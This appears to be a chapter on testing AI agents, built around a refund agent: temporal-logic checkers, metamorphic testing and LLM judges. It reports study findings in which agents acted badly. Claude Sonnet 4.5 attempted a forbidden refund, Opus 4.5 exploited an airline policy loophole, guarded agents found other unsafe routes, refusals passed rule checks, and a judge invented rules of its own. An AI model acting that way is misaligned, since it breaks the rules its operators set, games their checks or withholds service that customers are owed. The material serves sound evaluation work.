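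Agent traces are finite, and the logic has to allow for this. If a run could go on forever, nobody could show that the formula "the agent eventually pays" was false. On a finite trace, the formula is false if the trace ends without a payment. The tester therefore has to set the step limit carefully, because an agent cut off just before paying is counted as one that never would have paid.

### AgentLTL

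Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, turned temporal logic into a scoring system for agents. Their language can refer to tools, arguments, results and the number of calls. It can also make a rule apply to every item in a list, such as every file that the agent opened. A procedure is a set of constraints with weights, and the compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken constraints}}{\text{total weight of all constraints}}.$$

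For their benchmark, a program carries out each procedure correctly and derives six types of constraint from the resulting trace:

| What the constraint checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent took the right branch and avoided the wrong one | 2 |
| Arguments stated in the request are correct | 1.5 |
| The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4 |
| Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3 |
| The number of calls to a tool is correct | 3 |
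| All arguments are correct, including computed ones | 1 |

Suppose a refund procedure had one constraint of each type, for a total weight of 14.5. An agent that paid before verifying would break both ordering constraints and score $1 - 7/14.5 \approx 0.52$. AgentLTL also reports a verdict on each constraint, and these verdicts are more useful for testing than the score.

The benchmark has 12 procedures at five levels of difficulty that require between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times each in every setting. In the setting shown in the last column, the program blocked any call that broke a constraint and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it.

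| Model | Sequence checks passed | Compliance | Correct answers | Compliance with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 0.909 | 98.9% | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 0.874 | 43.3% | 0.829 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 0.831 | 82.8% | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 0.789 | 50.8% | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 0.735 | 94.4% | 0.823 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 0.617 | 32.5% | 0.717 |
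| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 0.596 | 55.6% | 0.867 |

Compliance and correctness measure different things. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed sequence, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed procedures fairly well but got most answers wrong. Warnings helped five of the seven models. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations, and three models complied less under it than under either of the other two settings. Elkoussy and Perez attribute this to the models having no chance to recover once the run ended.

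DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers were often right, so some of its departures from the sequence were probably harmless. Constraints derived from a single correct trace require the whole order of that trace, even if some of it doesn't matter. For the refund agent, the tester should write down only the orderings the policy requires.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. Its share of correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. These gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone, because it made up only half of the reward. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to the reference trace.

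Anyone who borrows AgentLTL should read its definitions closely. For example, `Before(verify, pay)` compares the first call to each tool and is false if either call is missing, so it would fail an agent that rightly refused to pay an impostor. It would also pass an agent that verified and paid one customer, then paid another without verifying them.

The basic statement "the agent called `verify`" refers to the trace as a whole. If the tester builds the formula above from such statements, trace B passes because it contains a verification somewhere, which lifts the restriction from the first call. To check the order of calls, the tester has to use the ordering predicates or write a function that examines one call at a time.

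### Rules that also read the shop's records

A rule that only requires verification before a refund will pass an agent that verifies Ben and then refunds Ana's order. The checker also has to confirm that the verification succeeded and that the verified customer owns the order. The trace may not show who owns the order, but the shop's database does.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the state of the tools as well as to earlier calls and their results. In its terms, the rule for paying a refund on order $o$ would be roughly

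$$\forall t:\; \text{pay}(o)\text{ at }t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\; \text{verified}(c)\text{ at }t' \;\wedge\; c = \text{owner}_t(o).$$

In words, every payment must come after a successful verification of a customer $c$ who owns the order. The rule also holds if the agent makes no payments, so an agent that refuses to pay an impostor passes.

The subscript on "owner" means that Agent-C reads the database just before the call at time $t$. This timing matters for a rule such as "never refund an order that already has a refund". A checker that looked up the order after the run would find the agent's own refund and fail every correct refund. To apply such rules to finished traces, the test program has to save the relevant records just before each call.

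During the run, Agent-C uses a solver to check before each tool call whether the call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues tried this on τ-bench and on 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one, the customer paid by credit card and demands that the refund go to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund although its instructions prohibited it.

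Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of the ordinary retail tasks but only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, it followed the formal rules every time and carried out none of the harmful requests. It also completed 80.5% of the ordinary tasks within the rules, up from 76.5%. Agent-C blocks any call that breaks its rules, so the perfect compliance is expected and is little evidence that those rules capture the policy.

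### What the tester has to supply

A formal rule checks only the conditions written into it. The retail policy in τ-bench allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but Kamath and colleagues' version accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`. Taken literally, their version would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless the payment tool rejected it. None of these formulas can determine whether the agent had a good reason for an exception, so those cases still need a person or a judge.

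The rules also work with symbols such as tool calls, while much of what matters in a refund conversation is said in words. Many shops require the customer's consent before a payment, and the customer may give it by saying "yes", "go ahead then" or "fine, whatever", none of which is a tool call. Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace. A rule can then require this call before a payment. But the trace looks the same if the agent records approval after misunderstanding the customer, or without asking at all. A button that the customer has to press would be better evidence of consent.

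### Agents that do nothing

Nearly every rule so far is a prohibition, and an agent that never calls a tool satisfies all prohibitions. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem when they asked models where to find functions in Python projects. Their rule required every name in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. They then told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain no names.

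The remedy is to pair each *safety property*, which says that something bad never happens, with a *progress property*, which says that something good eventually does. (Logicians call the latter *liveness*.) For the refund agent, the pair might be

$$\neg\,\text{pay}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{verify} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{allowed}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{pay},$$

where "allowed" is the generator's own record of whether the rules permit the refund. A program can detect a broken safety property in the middle of a run and block the call. It can judge progress only at the end, because the agent might still pay at the next step.

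The mix of scenarios also affects the pass rate. The small generator permits a refund in only one scenario in six. In the other five, the correct final state is the same as the original one, so an agent that does nothing would pass the final-state checker 83% of the time. Some published benchmarks have mistakenly rewarded inaction in this way. Reporting results for permitted and forbidden requests separately makes the problem visible, because the idle agent would score 0% on the permitted requests and 100% on the forbidden ones.

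In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. They cite one study on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, report gains on the same benchmark. The difference may be partly because Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call, but neither result establishes how much safety rules reduce task completion in general.

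Even matched pairs of properties don't catch every failure when the agent should refuse a request. An agent that explains to Ana why her refund request came too late and an agent that stops replying to her make the same tool calls and leave the database in the same state, so a checker can distinguish them only by reading the conversation.

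## Checking by comparing related runs

A metamorphic relation compares the outcomes of related runs, so it can test how an agent handles a refund request even when code can't determine whether the agent should grant it. Suppose a widow asks to return her late husband's last order 40 days after delivery, ten days past the deadline. Reasonable managers might disagree about whether her bereavement justifies an exception, but they would probably agree that the decision shouldn't depend on her spelling. A checker can therefore compare the decisions in runs that differ only in how well she spells.

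### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed this kind of check for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. If the map is large and the program reports a distance of 34 from *c* to *a*, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from *a* to *c* must also be 34. And if the route passes through *b*, the shortest distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* must add up to 34. The researchers put a bug in such a program and showed that these extra tests can reveal it.

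Testers usually ignore a test once it passes. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that the program still had errors and used each passed test to build new tests. They also suggested doing this with software already in use, as long as the new tests don't modify the live database. For example, a shop could reword yesterday's refund chats and run them against a copy of its records.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication between two or more inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the program's outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$:

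$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

In the map example, $R_{\text{in}}$ is "the second input swaps the endpoints of the first", and $R_{\text{out}}$ is "the distances are equal". The original input is called the *source* and the changed one the *follow-up*. If a deterministic program violates a valid relation, at least one of its outputs is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which.

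### Three relations for the refund agent

For the refund agent, $f(x)$ can be the total amount that the agent refunds, which a final-state checker reads from the database.

| Change to the scenario | What should hold | What the tester has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the customer's messages | The refund stays the same | The new wording keeps every relevant fact |
| Change the customer's name | The refund stays the same | The name changes in the shop's records too |
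| Move the purchase and delivery to a later date | The refund is at least as large | The date of the request stays the same, and the order has still arrived |

For the second relation, the name has to change in the records as well as in the message, because changing it only in the message would make the customer an impostor. The third relation is an inequality, which is useful for checking exceptions. If the agent pays the widow 40 days after delivery but would refuse her after 35, something is wrong, whatever the limit for bereaved customers should be.

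In their survey of 93 studies, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that a relation that is too strong causes false alarms, while one that is too weak misses failures. For example, the third relation would be too strong if the later purchase date fell during a clearance sale with no refunds.

An agent that always refuses, or always pays in full, satisfies all three relations. The tester therefore also needs changes that should alter the outcome. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and, as a control, an eighth that changes it. Four of the six mutations in the fuzzer U-Fuzz likewise required the agent's answer to change. For the refund agent, a tester could move an ordinary request from 25 to 45 days after delivery and require that the agent no longer grant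 a refund.

### Why one differing pair proves little

Identical runs of an agent can end differently, so a difference between two related runs may not be caused by the tester's change. Huo and colleagues compare this variation to *flaky* tests in ordinary software, which can pass or fail even when the program has not changed.

Suppose the tester runs the widow's request once with careful spelling and once with typing errors. The table shows two agents the tester might be testing.

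| | Chance of a refund, careful spelling | Chance of a refund, typing errors | Chance that one pair differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling has no effect | 70% | 70% | 42% |
| Spelling matters | 90% | 60% | 42% |

A pair differs when exactly one of its runs ends in a refund. The probability of this is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ in the first row and $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ in the second, so a checker that reports every differing pair would flag both agents equally often.

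The tester has to compare how often each version gets a refund. Suppose ten runs of each version produce nine refunds with careful spelling and six with typing errors. If the tester shuffled the 20 outcomes at random between the two versions, a gap of at least three would appear about 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the typing errors matter. If 50 runs of each version produced refunds in the same proportions, 45 and 30, shuffling would produce so large a gap only about once in 1,000 tries. The larger experiment costs $20 at 20 cents per conversation.

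For the same $20, the tester could run 50 different stories once in each version, then count the pairs in which only the careful writer got a refund and those in which only the careless one did. If spelling has no effect, the two counts should be similar. If the careful writer has a 90% chance of a refund in every story and the careless writer has a 60% chance, the tester can expect about 18 pairs of the first kind and 3 of the second. This covers more situations but measures only an average effect, so the effects can cancel out if the agent favours careful spelling in some stories and careless spelling in others.

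Zheng and colleagues recommend repeated runs and statistical tests for these reasons, and note that existing studies often run each case only once or a few times. They report that *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The ten-run result above should count as inconclusive. Testing many relations also produces false alarms. If an agent satisfies 100 relations and the tester flags every gap that chance would produce one time in 20, about five relations will wrongly appear to be violated.

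### How many violations are real faults

Statistics can't make up for a faulty relation. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers on software that processes language. They implemented 36 of them and used them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, on tasks such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether a review is positive. On average, the models' outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests.

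The researchers then read a sample of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They planned to take three violations from each of 324 combinations of model, task and relation, or 972 in all. (Their introduction gives the actual sample size as 937 and their results section as 967, which fits the plan better.) The plan gave each combination equal weight, however many violations it had, so the 62% is an average over combinations, and the share among all violations could be higher or lower.

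Bad changes to the input caused the most false alarms. One relation requires the answer to stay the same after a word is misspelled, but the misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The program treated different ways of saying "unknown" as different answers, and it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting, although Charles II was both to Charles I. A refund checker avoids most of these comparison errors because it compares amounts of money. Bad changes to the input remain a problem, since a language model that rewords the widow's message might leave out the death or the delivery date.

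Cho and colleagues also reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern, but a tester who had run each case only once would still have acted on many violations that usually don't recur.

Repeating the runs also did little to separate real faults from false alarms. In the sample the researchers had read, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad changes to the input. This makes sense, because a garbled question can produce an answer that differs from the original question's answer in every run. Testers should therefore read the reworded scenarios before repeating any runs.

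Relations also miss errors that the model makes consistently. The researchers compared the original answers with known correct answers and found that about 37% were wrong. In roughly three-quarters of those tests, the relation still held. These figures include some correct answers that the program failed to recognize, but the weakness is real, because a refund agent can pass the check by misreading the policy the same way in both versions.

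### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies metamorphic relations to agents that use tools. (This is not the Gupta who led the work on Bloom.) When two descriptions specify the same task, the same code checks the final state after both runs, regardless of the steps the agent took. For example, it might check that the cheapest flight has a confirmed booking in Bob's name.

The 20 tasks cover meetings, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each task with its original wording and with two levels of changes. The lighter level replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the requirements. The heavier level added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through.

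The benchmark also uses *fault injection*, which means making parts of a system fail on purpose to see how the rest responds. In half of the main runs, tools sometimes timed out, rejected a call because of a rate limit, or returned incomplete or outdated data. This tests another relation, which is that a brief fault that the agent can recover from shouldn't change the final result.

Gupta ran every combination twice, with two models and two agent designs, for a total of 960 runs. The ReAct design alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also makes the agent reflect on its failures. A separate experiment on types of fault brings the total to 1,280 runs.

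With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heavier changes. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each figure comes from 160 runs, made up of eight runs on each of the same 20 tasks. Gemini's drop amounts to 14 extra failures, and two badly reworded tasks could account for all of them. Both models date from 2024, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how well current agents would perform.

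The evidence on types of fault is thinner still:

| Injected fault | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Incomplete responses only | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But the gap between rate limits and timeouts is only four runs, and randomly shuffling the outcomes would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

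The paper's tables don't support its most striking claim, that the success rate in single runs overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%. In the breakdown by type of task, the widest gap is between 87.5% success in single runs and 75.0% success in both of two runs. That gap of 12.5 percentage points is an overestimate of 17% relative to the lower figure, and one failed run out of eight would be enough to produce it. Adding both rewording and faults lowers the rate from 96.9% to 84.0%, which makes the original figure about 15% too high. An overestimate of 20% to 40% is possible for other agents and harder tasks, but the paper's results don't show one.

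### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested much newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that many handled tool faults better than paraphrasing. The details of the study make its results on both tool faults and paraphrasing less general than that summary suggests.

For the wording test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The simulated customers were told to keep a similar style in later messages. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The large drops came mainly on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls, whereas slightly misreading a research question can lead the agent to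 take completely different steps. A refund agent's work is much more like the airline tasks than the GAIA questions.

Their measure of robustness can also hide changes. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to pass and pass five it used to fail, the agent still gets a perfect score. Applying a metamorphic relation to each task would expose all ten changes, given enough runs to rule out chance.

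The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, so the share of calls with a visible fault is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 2\%.$$

An agent that makes ten calls would then see no faults in about 80% of its runs. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the scores are high partly because the agents rarely had to handle a fault. ReliabilityBench, by contrast, passes the error directly to the agent. Its ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and its Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52.

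Neither test seems to include the timeout that matters most for refunds, in which the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. This can happen in a real shop, and an agent that simply tries again then pays the refund twice. In both sets of pseudocode, a timeout means that the tool never ran, so trying again is safe. To test for double refunds, the injector has to make the payment and then return a timeout, and the final-state checker has to count the refunds.

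### Differential testing

*Differential testing* runs two or more systems on the same input and compares the results. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of how file formats affect language models' work on documents, contrasts this with metamorphic testing, which changes the input and keeps the system the same. For the refund agent, the systems could be two models with the same instructions, or last month's agent and this month's.

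Comparing the old and new versions of an agent is useful before an update, because the tester can skip the scenarios in which nothing changed. But the old agent's results also vary between runs, so the tester should first compare it with itself. If two sets of old-agent runs disagree on 5% of scenarios, and the old and new agents disagree on 8%, most of the disagreements between versions are probably due to chance. The tester can run both versions several more times on the scenarios where they disagree, and review those where one version produces a result clearly more often than the other. Some of these changes will be improvements, such as a double refund that the new agent no longer pays.

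The tester can also track how often each version breaks a set of metamorphic relations. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends rerunning such tests whenever the model or its instructions change and watching for shifts in the failure rate. This works even with a fairly high rate of false alarms, because a badly reworded scenario is equally bad for both versions. If violations rise from 10% to 15% on the same scenarios, the rewording is unlikely to be the reason.

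Agreement between systems is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose two agents must each choose whether to pay or refuse, and each is wrong in 10% of scenarios. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of scenarios and both are right in 81%, so when they agree they are wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they instead share most of their errors, and both are wrong in 8% of scenarios, they agree in 96% of scenarios and are wrong in 8.3% of those. That is only slightly better than the 10% error rate of one agent alone.

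Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways. Two versions of the refund agent also share the shop's policy. If the policy sets a 30-day limit without a start date, both versions may count from the purchase instead of the delivery and refuse the same customers. Their agreement would then mostly reflect the policy's ambiguity.

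## Rules inferred from documents, and language models as judges

The refund policy's vaguest line is "make exceptions for good reason", and what a checker can do with it depends on how much the shop has already decided about which reasons count.

Suppose the staff manual lets employees extend the refund period if illness or a death in the family kept a customer from returning something on time. Code can't apply this rule as written, but a person or a language model can compare the chat with the manual.

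Other rules are only implied. The policy doesn't forbid the agent from suggesting a good reason to a customer who hasn't given one, but everyone at the shop would object if the agent did so. A person or a model has to infer such a rule before a checker can enforce it.

A run can reveal a *specification gap*, a situation for which the shop hasn't decided what should happen. For example, a customer asks for an exception because her dog died, and two managers disagree about whether that counts. If a checker flags the agent for paying her, changing the agent won't help until the shop makes a decision and adds it to the policy.

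### Specification gaps

Hollander, who developed the chip-testing language *e*, calls these gaps specification bugs. In his experience they do far more harm than mistakes in implementing a specification. In one of his examples, a delivery robot stood still and kept a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing, and nobody had written a rule about robots that do nothing. Such gaps are obvious afterwards but almost impossible to list in advance, so randomly generated scenarios are a good way to find them.

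Anthropic describes a τ²-bench run in which its model Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark counted the run as a failure, although the customer got a better result. In cases of this type, the policy banned changes to the cheapest tickets, and the model achieved the same effect through steps that the policy allowed. The wording of the policy permits this, but an airline that meant the ban seriously would agree that the run failed. Either way, the airline learns of a loophole that it has to close or accept.

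To separate gaps in the policy from mistakes by the agent or checker, the tester can show a flagged run to two or three people who know the policy, without telling them the checker's verdict. If they all think the agent was wrong, it probably was. If they all accept what it did, the checker raised a false alarm. If they still disagree after discussing it, the policy has a gap.

### Extracting rules from the agent's instructions

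Agent-Pex, a tool from Microsoft, uses language models to find rules in an agent's instructions and check traces against those rules. *Willful Disobedience* describes how it works.

1. **Import.** The program collects the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the messages from one run.
2. **Extraction.** A language model lists the rules it finds. Separate calls cover what the agent may say, the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and limits on the values it passes to tools. The model also predicts a plan and a final state for the customer's request.
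3. **Evaluation.** Judges compare the trace with each list and score it from 0 to 100. The overall score can't be higher than the lowest score on a list that the tool treats as critical.

For the airline agent in τ²-bench, the first two lists contained 68 and 36 rules. Evaluating a trace took about nine calls to GPT-5 mini and cost two cents.

The extraction model is restricted to listing rules that the instructions state explicitly. This reduces the risk of invented rules but leaves out implied ones. The predicted plan is less restricted. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but Agent-Pex lowered its score because it didn't look the bookings up again afterwards, a step that came from the model's predicted plan. Checking again is sensible, since tools can fail without reporting an error, but an airline that wants this check should add it to the instructions.

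The method is also circular, because the judges take the extracted rules as correct. The researchers checked one rule from each of ten extracted lists and found that nine were accurate and the tenth was missing a condition. If "get a manager's approval once refunds pass $500 in a month" becomes "get a manager's approval", the judge will fail every ordinary refund and cite a clear rule each time. Wrong refunds will pass if the agent and the extraction model misread the policy in the same way. The specifications that FLARE extracts from source code have the same weakness.

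Ten rules are too few to estimate the error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But Agent-Pex needs to extract the rules only once for each set of instructions. A person can compare 104 rules with the policy in an afternoon, and this would prevent a mistake in one rule from being repeated in thousands of verdicts.

People also reviewed 13 violations that one of the judges reported and confirmed them all. This suggests that the judge raises few false alarms, but the review didn't cover failures it missed. With a cut-off score of 65, the same judge flagged only 48% of the runs that had failed τ²-bench's own tests. Some of those failures were wrong database entries, which a judge can't reliably detect from the conversation.

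### What supports a verdict

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes a checker or acts as one. It sorts the studies by what someone would cite to defend a verdict. The last column applies these categories to the refund agent.

| Main authority for the verdict | Studies | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| A description of intended behaviour | 35 | The policy sets a 30-day limit |
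| The current program or its tests | 17 | This agent already pays in such cases |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Most shops would refuse |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the test | 7 | A manager's scoring guide |
| Another implementation | 5 | A second agent refuses |
| An earlier version | 2 | Last month's agent refused |
| Crashes or malformed output | 0 | The payment tool returned an error |

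In 42 of the 83 studies in the review, the checker needed no specification. Such a checker can test undocumented software, but when someone disputes a verdict, there is little to check it against. The review covers tests of ordinary software and excludes tests of language models, so its counts don't show how people test agents.

The distinction is still useful for agents, because knowing that a language model produced a verdict doesn't give anyone a reason to trust it. Two judges might both fail a refund, one because of the policy's 30-day limit and the other because of what shops usually do. The tester can require the judge to quote the policy line it relied on, use ordinary code to confirm that the line exists, and count any verdict without a genuine quotation as "undecided". The judge could still misapply a real line, but it couldn't fail a run by citing a line that isn't in the policy.

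Mughal and Bilal also found that only 13 studies deliberately put faults into a program to see whether the checker caught them. Most studies compared the checker with an existing one. Overly weak checks were reported as a problem in 38 studies and overly strict ones in 11, although how often researchers report a problem may differ from how often it occurs.

### Judges that add their own rules

A judge usually works from a *rubric*, a written guide to what counts as a failure, but it may also apply rules that aren't in the rubric. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, found an example in a system that turns questions about a telephone company's customers into database queries. One column contains income grades from A to E, plus the code "z" for some customers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often treated only A to D as valid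 and rejected queries that returned an E or a z for including "invalid grades", even though nothing in the question called for excluding them.

The researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had rejected 77% of those that people considered correct. The researchers also labelled a random sample of 200 and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.42 on this sample.

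Hiding the query results from the judge eliminated most of the false alarms, but the share of faulty queries it missed in the larger set rose from 14% to 60%. Replacing the judge worked much better, with Qwen3.6-27B scoring 0.94 and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.93 on the random sample. A stronger judge of refunds might still apply rules from other shops, so the tester should look for a pattern in its false alarms before trusting its verdicts.

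An apparent false alarm can also be a real failure of another kind. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether answers repeated a particular false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the claim. The reviewers found a different error in 22 and no clear false alarms. People who label runs to measure a judge's accuracy therefore need to answer the same question as the judge.

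### Inferring the final state from the trace

A judge can also help when the simulated shop has no database. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal developed *proxy state-based evaluation* to avoid the work of programming an environment (*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, 2026). They cite AppWorld, which took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build.

In this method, each scenario specifies the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting records, the expected final records and the expected behaviour of the agent. Language models simulate the customer and the tools. After every tool call, another model, the *state tracker*, reads the whole trace and writes down what the records should now contain. A lookup changes nothing, and a payment changes the records only if the tool reports success. At the end, a judge compares the inferred records and the conversation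 with the scenario to decide whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. A second judge looks for facts that the simulated customer or tools made up.

For the refund agent, the expected record might be "one refund of $60 on Ana's order". The verdict depends on comparing this written expectation with a record that a model has to infer.

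Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judges agreed more than 90% of the time. The details are less reassuring. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and both agreed with the judge about whether the agent had reached the goal in 82.7% of cases. For invented facts, the figure was 94.7% for both the tools and the customer. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be where the headline number comes from. (No whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7% or 94.7%, so the description of the sample or the measure must be slightly wrong.)

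The lowest figure is for the most important verdict. It is also a strict measure, because disagreement between the two experts also lowers it. The higher figures are weak evidence that the second judge is accurate. That judge found that the tools invented facts in only 1.33% of runs and the customer in 0.67%. If those rates are about right, a judge that never reported an invention would be correct about 99% of the time.

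People also checked 50 of the tracker's inferred states and found 92% correct. That is far better than models did in EnvSimBench, but the results may not conflict. EnvSimBench's scoring was very strict, and many of the 50 calls may have been lookups, which are easy to track because they change nothing.

Replacing the GPT-5 judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while keeping the same simulators, lowered success rates by 5 to 12 percentage points for all five agents but didn't change their ranking. The method therefore seems suitable for comparing agents that differ substantially, but a judge with this much error can't reliably detect a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

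### A good judge and a rare failure

Consider a much better judge. It catches 95% of real failures and raises a false alarm on only 1% of acceptable runs. If the refund agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 runs would produce these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

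The tester gets about 11 flags for every real failure, so only 9% of the flags are right. The judge's overall accuracy of 99.0% is misleading, because a judge that passed every run would be 99.9% accurate.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the company's judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. On a set of 2,482 artificial cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. When a supplier upgraded the model behind a judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. Rerunning a set of labelled traces after each upgrade would reveal such a shift quickly.

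### Correcting the observed rate

If the tester knows how often the judge makes each type of error, simple algebra can correct the failure rate. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $a$ the share of acceptable runs that it flags. The share of all runs that it flags, $r$, is then

$$r = s\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{r-a}{s-a}.$$

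*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978. The paper writes it in terms of correct answers instead of failures. In the example, $r$ is 1.094%, and the formula gives $(0.01094-0.01)/(0.95-0.01)=0.001$, the true rate.

The tester has to estimate $s$ and $a$ from runs that people have labelled. Small errors in these estimates matter little if failures are common. With a true failure rate of 20%, estimating the false alarm rate as 0.9% or 1.1% instead of 1% changes the estimated failure rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, using 0.9% doubles the estimated failure rate to 0.2%, and using 1.1% makes it negative.

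People would have to label about 38,000 acceptable runs to estimate the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points. But a random sample of that size would contain about 38 real failures, and counting them would give the failure rate to within about 0.03 percentage points without a judge. Lee and colleagues similarly find that the correction beats human labels alone only for some combinations of failure rate and judge accuracy.

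The correction also depends on the gap $s-a$. If the judge flags failures and acceptable runs equally often, the gap is zero and the formula is undefined, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes. A small gap magnifies errors. If the gap is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the corrected estimate by ten percentage points.

Reusing error rates measured on a different agent is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad runs changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can differ depending on which model is being judged. On biology questions, the gap for one judge was 0.09 when it assessed answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it assessed answers from Qwen 2.5. In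 one such comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

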